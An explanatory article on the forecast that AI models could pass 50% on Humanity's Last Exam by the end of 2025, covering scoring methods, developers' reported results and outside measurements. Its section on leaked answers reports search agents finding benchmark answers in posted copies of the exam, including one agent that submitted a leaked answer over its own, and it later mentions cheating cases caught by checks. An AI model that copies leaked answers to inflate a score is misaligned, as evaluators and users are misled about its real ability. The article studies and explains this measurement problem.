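# The Forecast That AI Models Could Pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the End of 2025

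## The exam and the forecast of January 2025

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of difficult academic questions for testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released it in January 2025. The best models at the time got fewer than one question in ten right. In the accompanying paper, the authors wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of the year. Whether models did so depends on which scores one counts.

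A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which researchers give to each new model so they can compare scores. Many older benchmarks were about as hard as the SAT, the American college entrance exam, according to The Star's *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025), a column syndicated from The New York Times. They became too easy as models improved. The usual example is MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test across many academic subjects that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, had created with colleagues. By the end of 2024, the leading models all scored above 90% on it, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for writing a harder test.

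*OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025) traces the idea for the exam to a conversation between Elon Musk and Hendrycks, who advises Musk's company xAI. Musk looked at the MMLU questions, called them "undergrad level" and asked for problems fit for a world-class expert.

### From 70,000 attempts to a public exam

Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. Most of the writers were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. As an incentive, the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and the chance to co-author the paper for anyone with an accepted question. Each question needed a written solution and one short answer that specialists would accept. The organisers ruled out open-ended questions, matters of interpretation and anything that a quick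 web search would settle. The published samples include a question about how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports and a request to translate a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

The organisers tested each question on AI models before it could go to human reviewers. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) list the models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The organisers also tested questions without images on two models related to o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since models sometimes guess correctly. The organisers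 logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

Two rounds of human review followed. In the first, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field graded each question against a rubric and sent its author suggestions, which reduced the pool to about 6,000. In the second, organisers and trained reviewers chose the final set from the questions that first-round reviewers had rated good or outstanding. Reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, a limit that later caused problems. The organisers published 3,000 questions and kept others as a private set. A model that scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones.

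The public set soon shrank, and from spring 2025 it held 2,500 questions. Scale AI and CAIS paid people to report serious errors until 21 March 2025, and the organisers also looked for questions that a search engine could answer. About 24% of the 2,500 questions are multiple choice, with five or more options, and the rest require an exact answer. About 14% can't be understood without an image. Mathematics makes up 41% of the set, compared with 11% for biology and medicine and 10% for computer science, so progress in mathematical reasoning would raise the score more than progress in a subject like classics.

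Phan and colleagues acknowledged that low scores were partly by design, because they had removed questions that existing models could answer. This screening does not put a later model with different gaps in its knowledge at the same disadvantage. Some of any early rise in HLE scores could therefore come from how the organisers chose the questions, in addition to real improvement in the models.

### Marking and the first scores

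Marking is automated. A standard prompt asks the model for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second language model, the judge, then picks out the final answer and compares it with the answer key. It accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction, and small numerical differences. The judge's instructions, printed in the *Nature* version, are not to solve the problem itself and not to argue for any answer except the official one. This makes marking cheap and fairly consistent. Because the judge follows the key, a model with the right answer gets no credit where the key is wrong.

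Phan and colleagues ran the first tests themselves, using the original 3,000 questions and allowing no web search or other tools. GPT-4o scored 3.3% and o1 scored 9.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored highest at 9.4%, but it could not read images and took only the text questions, so its score does not put it ahead of o1. After the clean-up, the team tested the models again on the 2,500 questions and replaced GPT-4o as judge with o3-mini, another OpenAI model.

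| Model | 3,000 questions, GPT-4o as judge | 2,500 questions, o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| o1 | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 9.4% | 8.5% |

Every score dropped, by 1.1 points at most. The questions and the judge changed together, so it is impossible to tell from these figures which change lowered the scores. The differences are small in any case, as o1's 8.0% has a reported margin of error of 1.1 points either way.

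Scores this low are not very informative. Guessing on the multiple-choice part of the 2,500 questions would earn up to about five points, and three of the five models in the table scored no higher. Phan and colleagues warned against reading much into small changes near zero. They found the models' stated confidence more informative. A well-calibrated model is right half the time when it states 50% confidence, but these models usually gave wrong answers with high confidence. Their calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was above 80% for every model in the first round of tests.

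### The forecast and its reasoning

The forecast comes near the end of the paper, in a short discussion of future models. Phan and colleagues wrote that it was "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy on HLE by the end of 2025". They reasoned that AI was advancing quickly and that scores on other benchmarks had risen from near zero to near perfect in a short time. Their examples were GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the 2024 ARC Prize, a contest built around abstract puzzles. They did not fit a trend line or offer a model of progress.

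Precedent made a jump from 9% to 50% on HLE in about eleven months possible, but hardly the default expectation. In Scale AI's launch statement, Hendrycks offered a third example, the MATH benchmark of competition problems. The best model scored under 10% when he released it in 2021, and scores passed 90% three years later. At an even pace, that is about 27 points a year, which would have left HLE in the mid-30s at the end of 2025. But benchmark scores seldom climb evenly, and they had risen faster on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Time reported that available models scored only 2% on it, but OpenAI's o3, announced a month after the benchmark, reached 25.2%.

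Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, which have one checkable answer, and a command of current scientific knowledge. They cautioned that it would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own, or that anyone had built "artificial general intelligence", a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. HLE might be the last academic exam needed for models, they added, but it was "far from the last benchmark for AI". They did not tie expert level to 50% or any other score.

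### What the wording leaves open

The sentence contains no probability. Someone who put the chance at 20% could call the outcome "plausible", as could someone who put it at 70%, and "could" weakens the claim further. If every model had stalled at 15%, the authors could still have said that 50% was plausible in January. Readers can check whether the event happened and judge whether the authors were right to take it seriously, but they can't score the forecast without a probability.

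The event is also loosely defined. Phan and colleagues wrote of "models" and "accuracy on HLE" without specifying whether a model may search the web or run code, or whether a system that runs several copies of a model on one question and merges their answers counts as a model. They also did not say whether a score on the text-only subset would count. Using that subset can change a score by several percentage points, since a model that fails every image question needs about 58% on the rest to reach 50% overall. They did not say who must measure the score either, and a developer that reports its own score chooses the settings and often the judge.

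The most natural guide to the forecast's meaning is how the paper tested models. "Humanity's Last Exam" reports scores for single models without tools, marked by its authors' own judge, and uses the full question set for every model that could read images. On that reading, the forecast concerns a score of the same kind as o1's 9.1%. The treatment of search supports this reading. During the clean-up, the paper's authors looked for questions that a model got right with a search tool and wrong without one, audited each by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. This suggests that the benchmark is meant to test what a model knows and can work out, but that is an inference from their methods. The forecast's wording also allows a tool-using system to count as a "model", and by the end of 2025 many of the systems people used did search the web.

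A score near 50% on 2,500 questions also has a sampling margin of about two points either way, by the same calculation that gives o1's score a margin of 1.1 points. Reported scores of 49.5% and 50.5% are therefore the same result for practical purposes, although only the second exceeds 50%.

### How people took it at the time

Not all coverage kept the paper's hedge. Quartz kept the word "plausible" in its launch coverage. The Decoder, in *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*, reported that the developers predicted AI systems *will* answer more than half the questions by late 2025, a much firmer prediction than any in the paper.

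Hendrycks was, if anything, more cautious than the paper about timing. "We can't predict how quickly the models will advance," Hendrycks said in the launch statement, adding that time would tell how long the remaining questions would stay unsolved. Hendrycks was bolder about what the threshold meant. In remarks that McKenna reported in February 2025, Hendrycks said that once models score over 50%, it is safe to say that humans have met their match at answering such questions. The remark, as McKenna reported it, included no date or probability. The boldest public forecast came from outside the project. After a first tool-assisted system raised the record that month, Frank Downing of the investment firm ARK Invest wrote that HLE "could be saturated within the next 12 months", which would mean scores near the top of the scale, well past 50%.

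Critics quoted by The Decoder at the exam's launch doubted that it measured anything important, and said little about the forecast date. Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that the essence of humanity is the ability to keep taking on questions nobody had imagined before, which a static test cannot capture. Niels Rogge, an AI specialist, considered practical skills more valuable than recalling obscure facts. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, said researchers keep producing academic questions because they are easy to write and mark, while a test of whether a system could do an intern's job would reveal more but is much harder to build. Kevin Zhou, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told The New York Times that there is "a big gulf" between taking an exam and working as a researcher.

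Phan and colleagues had conceded most of these points in their discussion section. The objections apply more strongly to Hendrycks's remark about humans meeting their match, and to the idea that 50% is a milestone for AI in general.

### The missing sentence in *Nature*

The forecast remained in the later preprint by Phan and colleagues, which had 2,500 questions and revised scores. It does not appear in the *Nature* version, which the journal accepted on 25 November 2025, about five weeks before the deadline, and published on 28 January 2026, four weeks after it. The discussion in that version keeps the sentence about benchmarks going quickly from near-zero to near-perfect scores, then moves straight to what high accuracy would demonstrate. The line about the last academic exam is also gone, and the abstract's description of HLE changed from "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of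 its kind" in January 2025 to an expert-level benchmark.

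## Scores during 2025, with and without tools

Scores on HLE rose from under 10% in January 2025 to 50.0% in December, but the model that scored 50.0% could search the web and run code. Among models without those tools, the highest score reported at launch that year was 41.0%. Nearly all the figures come from developers, who ran the exam on their own models and published the results in launch announcements.

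### The year's scores

OpenAI's deep research, an agent that runs many web searches before it answers, got the first high score on 2 February. It scored 26.6%, almost three times o1's 9.1%. The stronger underlying model, an early version of o3, was probably a bigger reason for the gain than search. OpenAI released o3 in April, and AiNews gave its launch scores as 20.32% without tools and 24.90% with Python and browsing. Without tools, o3 was therefore already 11 points ahead of o1, and tools added fewer than five points.

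xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. It scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them, and a more expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, scored 44.4% with tools. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and it scored 24.8% without tools according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). The same table lists o3 at 20.2%, slightly below its launch figure, because OpenAI had run the launch test on an earlier version of HLE. Stark Insider (2025) reproduced OpenAI's chart for the full set, in which GPT-5 Pro scored 42.0% with Python and web search. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that this was just behind Grok 4 Heavy. It was slightly ahead of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which scored 41.6% according to Vellum.

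Without tools, the two newest flagship models of the summer both scored about 25%. Google had already scored higher with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a system that reasons along several lines at once. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) noted its score of 34.8% in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, though outside developers could not yet test it. In November, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that Gemini 3 Pro, Google's standard flagship, had scored 37.5% and Gemini 3 Deep Think 41.0%, both without tools.

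| Date (2025) | Model | No tools | With tools | Question set | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | OpenAI deep research | – | 26.6% | Original public set | OpenAI |
| 16 April | o3 | 20.3% | 24.9% | Earlier version of HLE | OpenAI |
| 9 July | Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | Full set | xAI |
| 9 July | Grok 4 Heavy | – | 44.4% | Full set | xAI |
| 9 July | Grok 4 Heavy | – | 50.7% | Text-only subset | xAI |
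| July | ChatGPT agent | – | 41.6% | Full set | OpenAI |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 34.8% | – | Not stated | Google |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | 24.8% | – | Full set | OpenAI |
| 7 August | GPT-5 Pro | – | 42.0% | Full set | OpenAI |
| November | Kimi K2 Thinking | 23.9% | 44.9% | Text-only subset | Moonshot AI |
| November | Kimi K2 Thinking, "heavy" mode | – | 51.0% | Text-only subset | Moonshot AI |
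| November | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | Full set | Google; Scale AI for the no-tools score |
| November | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 41.0% | – | Not stated | Google |
| December | Gemini Deep Research agent | – | 46.4% | Not stated | Google |
| 11 December | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 25.7% | 42.7% | Full set | OpenAI |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34.5% | 45.5% | Full set | OpenAI |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6% | 50.0% | Full set | OpenAI |

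Two systems in the table scored above 50%, both on the text-only subset. The Chinese company Moonshot AI got its 51.0% by running eight attempts at each question and having the model merge them.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because each company chose its own setup. OpenAI reported 42.0% for GPT-5 Pro, but when Google launched its Deep Research agent in December, the comparison figure for the same model was 38.9%, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google’s New Deep Research Agent Scores SoTA Results on Benchmarks*. Outside checks were rare. Google (2026) took Gemini 3 Pro's score from Scale AI's leaderboard but computed Deep Think's itself.

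### What search, code and parallel attempts add

Search supplies facts that a model does not remember. For example, a model that has never learned the answer to the question about the hummingbird's tendons cannot work it out by reasoning, but it might find a paper on bird anatomy. Code execution helps with calculation, which matters in an exam that is 41% mathematics. In one published sample question, the model must identify which classes of graphs make a certain random process settle into a uniform distribution. A model with Python can simulate the process on small graphs and rule out the options that fail.

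Developers usually switched on search and Python together, so their scores do not show how much each tool helped. Han and colleagues isolated the effect of search using agents from the search company Perplexity. Perplexity's strongest agent, Sonar Deep Research, scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it.

Tools added under 5 points to o3's score, about 8 to Gemini 3 Pro's, 13 to Grok 4's and GPT-5.2 Pro's, and 17 to GPT-5.1 Thinking's. Training explains some of the variation. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach Grok 4 to choose its own search queries and decide when to run code. But OpenAI had trained o3 to use tools in the same general way, and o3 gained much less on HLE, so the training method can't explain all of it.

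Between GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the score without tools rose by 8.8 points, while the score with tools rose by only 2.8. The most likely reason is that many of the questions GPT-5.2 could newly answer without tools were ones GPT-5.1 could already answer by searching or calculating. The comparison is slightly imperfect because OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting.

Parallel test-time compute means running several attempts on one question and combining them into a single answer. It helps only when some attempts are right and others wrong, and the system can pick out a right one. Google credited Deep Think's result to this kind of reasoning, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 Pro as working the same way.

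These gains were smaller than the gains from tools. Deep Think scored 3.5 points more than Gemini 3 Pro without tools, and Grok 4 Heavy scored 5.8 points more than Grok 4 with tools. GPT-5.2 Pro beat GPT-5.2 Thinking by 2.1 points without tools and 4.5 with tools, at twelve times the price per token (a small chunk of text that developers use as the unit for billing). OpenAI's launch post does not explain how GPT-5.2 Pro works, but the model presumably works like GPT-5 Pro.

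A "no tools" score can therefore involve more than one attempt at a question. Deep Think scored 41.0% without tools, but it is quite different from the single models that Phan and colleagues tested in January. Gemini 3 Pro's 37.5% is more comparable to those models' scores.

### Grok 4 Heavy and the first claim to 50%

xAI announced in July that Grok 4 Heavy was "the first model to score 50% on Humanity's Last Exam". If that were true without qualification, the forecast would have come true with almost six months to spare. Further down the same announcement, xAI gave the exact figure as 50.7% and added that it was for the text-only subset. On the full set, with Python and internet access, Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%.

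Grok 4 Heavy's scores of 50.7% on the text-only questions and 44.4% on the full set are consistent only if it did very badly on questions with images or if xAI produced the two scores in different ways. About 86% of the questions are text-only. If the model also got 50.7% of those right in the full-set run, they would contribute 0.86 × 50.7 = 43.6 points to the total. That would leave 0.8 points for the 14% of questions with images, an accuracy of about 6%, or roughly 20 right out of 350. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score nearly as high if the image questions have the same share of multiple choice as the rest of the exam.

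xAI does not state that the setups matched. The text-only figure appears alongside a chart of performance during training, with a curve for extra test-time compute, and the company may have allowed more attempts or more time in that run. Suppose the model had actually answered a quarter of the image questions correctly in the full-set run. Its accuracy on text in that run would then have been about 47.6%, also short of 50%. There is no way to choose between these explanations from the published numbers.

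The 50.7% score left out the exam's image questions, which made the target easier for a model that struggles with images, so citing the score without that qualifier was misleading. Even Han and colleagues at Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, cited 50.7% as the best score with web search on "this benchmark" without mentioning the omission.

### GPT-5.2 Pro and 50.0%

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than three weeks before the forecast period ended. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists GPT-5.2 Pro's scores as 36.6% without tools and 50.0% with search and Python. OpenAI did not highlight the 50.0% score, which appears in an appendix, labelled "HLE".

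That label does not name the question set. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a product page comparing rival models, lists GPT-5.2 Thinking's scores from the same OpenAI table under "full set, text + MM" (MM means multimodal, or questions with images). If Google is right, GPT-5.2 Pro's score almost certainly covers the full set too, which makes it a much stronger result than Grok 4 Heavy's 50.7%.

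The forecast was that models could *exceed* 50%. On 2,500 questions, assuming one run through the exam, a score that rounds to 50.0% means 1,249, 1,250 or 1,251 correct answers, and only 1,251 is more than half. This difference is far smaller than the sampling margin and matters only for judging the forecast by its exact wording. OpenAI cautioned that it had run the benchmarks in a research environment at maximum reasoning effort, so ChatGPT users might see slightly different results.

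### Searchable questions and leaked answers

Whether GPT-5.2 Pro's score should count depends on whether one accepts the use of search. Phan and colleagues screened out easily searchable questions, but their standard was only that nobody could answer a question quickly from the internet. That did not rule out questions an agent could answer by reading dozens of pages and combining what it found. The screening also relied on the search tools of early 2025, so a stronger agent could find answers that those tools missed.

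A more serious difficulty is that the exam is on the internet. Its organisers published the questions and answers on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. Visitors must request access to the official copy, but other users downloaded it and posted open copies. Some also removed the "canary string", a unique piece of text that developers use to detect a benchmark and keep it out of their training data. An agent that searches for a question can find one of these copies and read the answer.

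Between mid-May and mid-June 2025, Han and colleagues gave the 2,500 HLE questions to three Perplexity agents to measure how often they retrieved leaked copies of the benchmark. They logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any web address contained both "huggingface" and "hle". Each agent had 80 to 86 flagged questions, about 3.4% of the total. Accuracy on flagged questions was more than 10 percentage points higher than on the rest for Sonar Pro and 20 points higher for Sonar Deep Research. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a leaked copy and submitted the leaked answer.

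The researchers reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, since those questions might have been easier than the rest. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points, which is good evidence that the agents were using the leaked answers. But a 15-point gain on 3.4% of the questions adds only about half a point to the overall score. That could change the order of two models with close scores, and it would matter for a score of exactly 50.0%, but it cannot explain a 13-point gap between the same model with and without tools.

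Half a point is a low estimate, because the check looked only for Hugging Face addresses and would have missed a blog post or research paper that quoted a question. To check for other leaks, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before the exam's release. HLE scores fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research, but stayed well above those without search, so a large part of the benefit came from pages that could not have copied the exam. Perplexity's date filter is imperfect because it depends on pages carrying a correct date, and some of the later pages it excluded may have been legitimate sources, but the test is still evidence against the idea that high scores with search come mostly from copying.

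It is unclear how well these numbers apply to the models in the table. Han and colleagues also tested agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. Outsiders can't easily check what these agents read, because that requires full logs. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 study that includes HLE's medical questions, used an open model called Tongyi Deep Research for its main experiments partly for that reason.

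OpenAI (2025) had already described two precautions in its April announcement of o3, before the Scale AI study came out. It blocked sites where it had seen models cheat, and it used a second model to check each attempt for signs that the first had found a page whose main purpose was to give the answer. Any such attempt counted as wrong, but using a textbook or scholarly paper that happened to contain the answer was acceptable. Most of the attempts that failed this check involved problems whose exact solution appeared on several websites unrelated to HLE, so some searchable questions had survived the organisers' screening.

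Blocklists then became common. OpenAI labels GPT-5 Pro's setting "search with blocklist" in its chart, and Google labels its setting similarly, with Hugging Face among the blocked sites. For GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI lists only search and Python, so it is unclear whether it used a blocklist for the 50.0% result. xAI does not mention a blocklist in its announcement of Grok 4 either.

### Should scores with tools count?

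Han and colleagues concluded that exams like HLE are "fundamentally unsuitable" for testing systems that search. Besides leaks, they pointed out that the exam does not measure how well a system finds and uses information, and that its questions do not depend on recent events. For search agents they recommended tests such as BrowseComp, which OpenAI designed around facts that are hard to find. Ziwen Han was also one of the lead authors of the HLE paper, so this view is some evidence of what the exam's makers had in mind.

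The opposing argument is that using tools is part of what a model can do. By the end of 2025, people could expect a leading chatbot to search and calculate when asked a hard question. The specialists who wrote HLE questions were also free to use references and software. Knowing what to look up, judging the sources and applying them to a graduate-level problem all take ability. If search made the exam trivial, the best models with tools would not still have failed half the questions in December.

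For the AIME mathematics competition, OpenAI advised readers not to compare scores with tools directly to scores without them. It presented the scores with tools as evidence of how well a model uses the tools available to it. The same approach makes sense for HLE. A score with tools is a fair measure of a system's ability to answer hard questions, but it fits poorly in the series of scores without tools that began with o1's 9.1%.

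The case for counting scores with code execution is stronger than the case for counting scores with search, since a model can't find a leaked answer by running a calculation offline. A score with Python alone would have avoided most of the dispute over whether scores with tools should count. OpenAI reported a Python-only score for FrontierMath in its GPT-5.2 results, but for HLE it reported only a score without tools and a score with both search and Python.

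## Where the forecast stood at the deadline, and when 50% was passed

By 31 December 2025, no model had scored above 50% on the full set without tools, and the best single model with tools had scored exactly 50.0%. Some text-only scores were slightly higher. The only full-set score above 50% came from the video-meeting company Zoom, which had combined models from OpenAI and Google. Single models passed 50% on the full set with tools early in 2026, and without tools in April.

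### The position on 31 December 2025

Without tools, as in the exam's first tests in January 2025, models fell well short of 50%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5%, which corresponds to 938 correct answers out of 2,500, 313 too few to pass half. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 41.0%, still nine points short.

GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 50.0% with tools is too close to the threshold to show whether its true accuracy is above 50%. An exam score estimates how often a model would answer questions of this kind correctly, and it depends partly on which questions the organisers included. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 2,500, that is 0.01, or one percentage point. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, so a score of 50.0% is consistent with a true accuracy from about 48% to 52%. A score on the full set must reach about 52% to be clearly above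 the threshold.

Arguably, the forecast concerned accuracy on HLE itself, not on a larger pool of imaginary questions. If so, only the number of correct answers matters, and OpenAI's rounded score doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 Pro got more than half. But that number would probably change slightly if the same model took the test again, because these models do not answer identically every time.

By the end of November, three systems had scored above 50% on the text-only subset with tools. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, compiled from developers' own reports, lists Grok 4 Heavy at 50.7%, DeepWriter at 50.9% and Kimi K2 Thinking in "heavy" mode at 51.0%. The subset has 2,158 questions, which gives a margin of error of 2.1 points, so none of the three was clearly above 50% even on this easier target.

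### Zoom's combined system

On 29 December, two days before the deadline, Zoom reported a score of 53.0% on the full set. Zoom's chief technology officer, Huang, announced the result in *Zoom AI* (2025). The system used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Huang had described the method earlier that month in *Zoom AI sets new state-of-the-art benchmark on Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Several models propose answers, challenge one another's reasoning and revise it, and then a final verification step checks all of their output and selects one answer.

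GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro had each scored about 45.5% with tools, so the combination did roughly seven points better than either model alone. A gain of that size is possible if the two models fail on different questions and the system can often select the right answer. An earlier version with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.2 had scored 48.1%, only 2.3 points above Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 alone had scored only 35.2% with tools, so it probably had fewer correct answers to add.

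Zoom's full-set score of 53.0% is three standard errors above 50%. A system with a true accuracy of 50% would score that high about once in 740 attempts. The score is also consistent with Zoom's 55.2% on the text-only questions, because together they imply that the system got about 39% of the image questions right. That is far more believable than the few per cent implied by Grok 4 Heavy's two scores.

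This is the best evidence that the forecast came true on time, but Zoom ran the test itself, and Huang's announcement does not name the judge. It is also debatable whether the system counts as a "model". *Zoom Claims AI Crown with Benchmark Victory Over OpenAI and Google* (Law, 2026) described it as sending queries to specialised models from other companies. The forecast's wording doesn't rule out such a system, but Phan and colleagues had tested one model at a time.

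### Outside measurements

Neither of the exam's two makers had recorded a score near 50% by the deadline. Scale AI had measured Gemini 3 Pro at 37.5%, plus or minus 1.9 points. The highest score on the Center for AI Safety's own dashboard on 2 February 2026 was 38.3%, also for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026).

The gap was wider for GPT-5.2. OpenAI reported 34.5% without tools, while Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, got 31.4%, according to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review of the model. There are several possible reasons for such a gap:

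- **Reasoning effort.** Developers can set how long a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI used the highest setting, "xhigh", and Artificial Analysis used "high".
- **Question set.** Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* covers only the 2,158 text-only questions. Scores on these are usually higher than on the full set, so this cannot explain why its figure was lower.
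- **Judge and prompt.** Scale AI warns that different judges and prompts can disagree on edge cases, such as how precise a numerical answer must be, and asks testers to publish both.

Sampling error is a poor explanation because the two testers used mostly the same questions, so any luck in the choice of questions largely cancels out. Reasoning effort is the most likely cause, although changing it by one setting does not always affect the score much. Artificial Analysis later measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% on its highest effort setting and 54.4% on the next one down.

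Outside testers sometimes report higher scores than developers do. Scale AI measured GPT-5 at 25.3% in August 2025, half a point above OpenAI's figure. But a three-point gap like the one for GPT-5.2 would put GPT-5.2 Pro's 50.0% clearly below the threshold. These outside leaderboards mostly test models without tools, so they can't be used to check that score.

The private held-out set could have shown whether training on the public questions had inflated any of these scores. Scale AI said in August 2025 that it did not report results on the private set, and the statement was still on its leaderboard in November 2026. By then the Center for AI Safety had moved some of the private questions into a revised exam.

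### What other forecasters expected

For much of 2025, people on public forecasting sites thought a score above 50% was more likely than not. On Metaculus, *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) opened in March and asked for the best score on the full set before 2026. When 14 people had answered, their median forecast was 64.6% and the lower quartile was 50.6%, or about a three-in-four chance of passing 50%. When 24 had answered, Metaculus showed an estimate of 55.4%.

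Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were less confident. In late May, they gave a 55% chance on the question *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* that the best full-set score would exceed 50%. By early December, the chance had dropped to 11%. The rules allowed scores from Scale AI's leaderboard "or other credible sources", which left it unclear whether a developer's score with tools would count.

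A second market, Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, was stricter. It relied on Scale AI's leaderboard if that was still up to date at the end of the year. In August, traders gave the bands above 50% a combined chance of 57%. Scale AI's figure for Gemini 3 Pro made 30–40% the correct band, which traders had given a 13% chance. The forecast in *Humanity's Last Exam* that models could pass 50% was therefore not unusually optimistic.

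### The first clear passes in 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 Thinking was the first single model with a reported score above 50% on the full set. It scored 50.2% with tools on 27 January 2026, but the 0.2-point difference is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first to clearly pass 50%, on 5 February, 36 days after the deadline.

Anthropic first reported Opus 4.6's score as 53.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a technical report on its abilities and safety, records a correction to 53.0% twelve days after release. An improved check had found three more cases of cheating. Three questions out of 2,500 are worth 0.12 points, so the model's score was still above 50%.

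The table gives developers' own scores on the full set.

| Release date (2026) | Model | Developer | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot AI | – | 50.2% |
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 40.0% | 53.0% |
| 12 February | Gemini 3 Deep Think (updated) | Google | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 44.4% | 51.4% |
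| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 39.8% | 52.1% |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | – | 58.7% |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta | 42.8% | 50.4% |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 46.9% | 54.7% |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 41.4% | 52.2% |

The updated Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 48.4% without tools in February. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported this as the highest score so far, although Opus 4.6 had scored 53% with tools a week earlier. The first clear pass without tools came on 7 April, 97 days after the deadline, when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 56.8%, exceeding 50% by more than three times the margin of error.

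Without tools, Mythos Preview scored well ahead of the next best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 44.4% in a comparison posted on Hacker News, a technology discussion site. Tools added 7.9 points to Mythos Preview's score and 13 points to Opus 4.6's, so the newer model could answer more of the exam from its own knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, and the other models released that April still scored below 50% without tools.

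Anthropic chose the settings for both Mythos Preview scores and used its own Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. According to online notes on the system card, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss HLE during the run with tools. Opus 4.6 also reviewed every transcript for signs that the model had found an answer on such a site, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. These precautions are irrelevant to the 56.8% score because a model without search cannot look up a leaked answer, though it could have seen one during training.

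Comparisons still often mixed scores from different categories. There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, put Kimi K2.6 at the top of a list with 54.0%, a score achieved with tools. The same list gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's score without tools, 44.4%. When both models used tools, their scores differed by 2.6 points.

### Outside confirmation and the latest scores

Outside testers later confirmed that models could pass 50% without tools. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis had measured Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, at 55.5% on the text-only subset. Artificial Analysis allowed each model one answer per question.

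Scale AI's leaderboard is a stricter test because it uses the full set and the same judge, o3-mini, for every model. In November 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, only one of its 55 entries was above 50%. That model scored 54.8%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points, and the second scored 46.5%. The leaderboard doesn't include every new model, so others may also have been able to pass 50%. The top model's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, with a calibration error of 39%, compared with more than 80% for the models that Phan and colleagues first tested.

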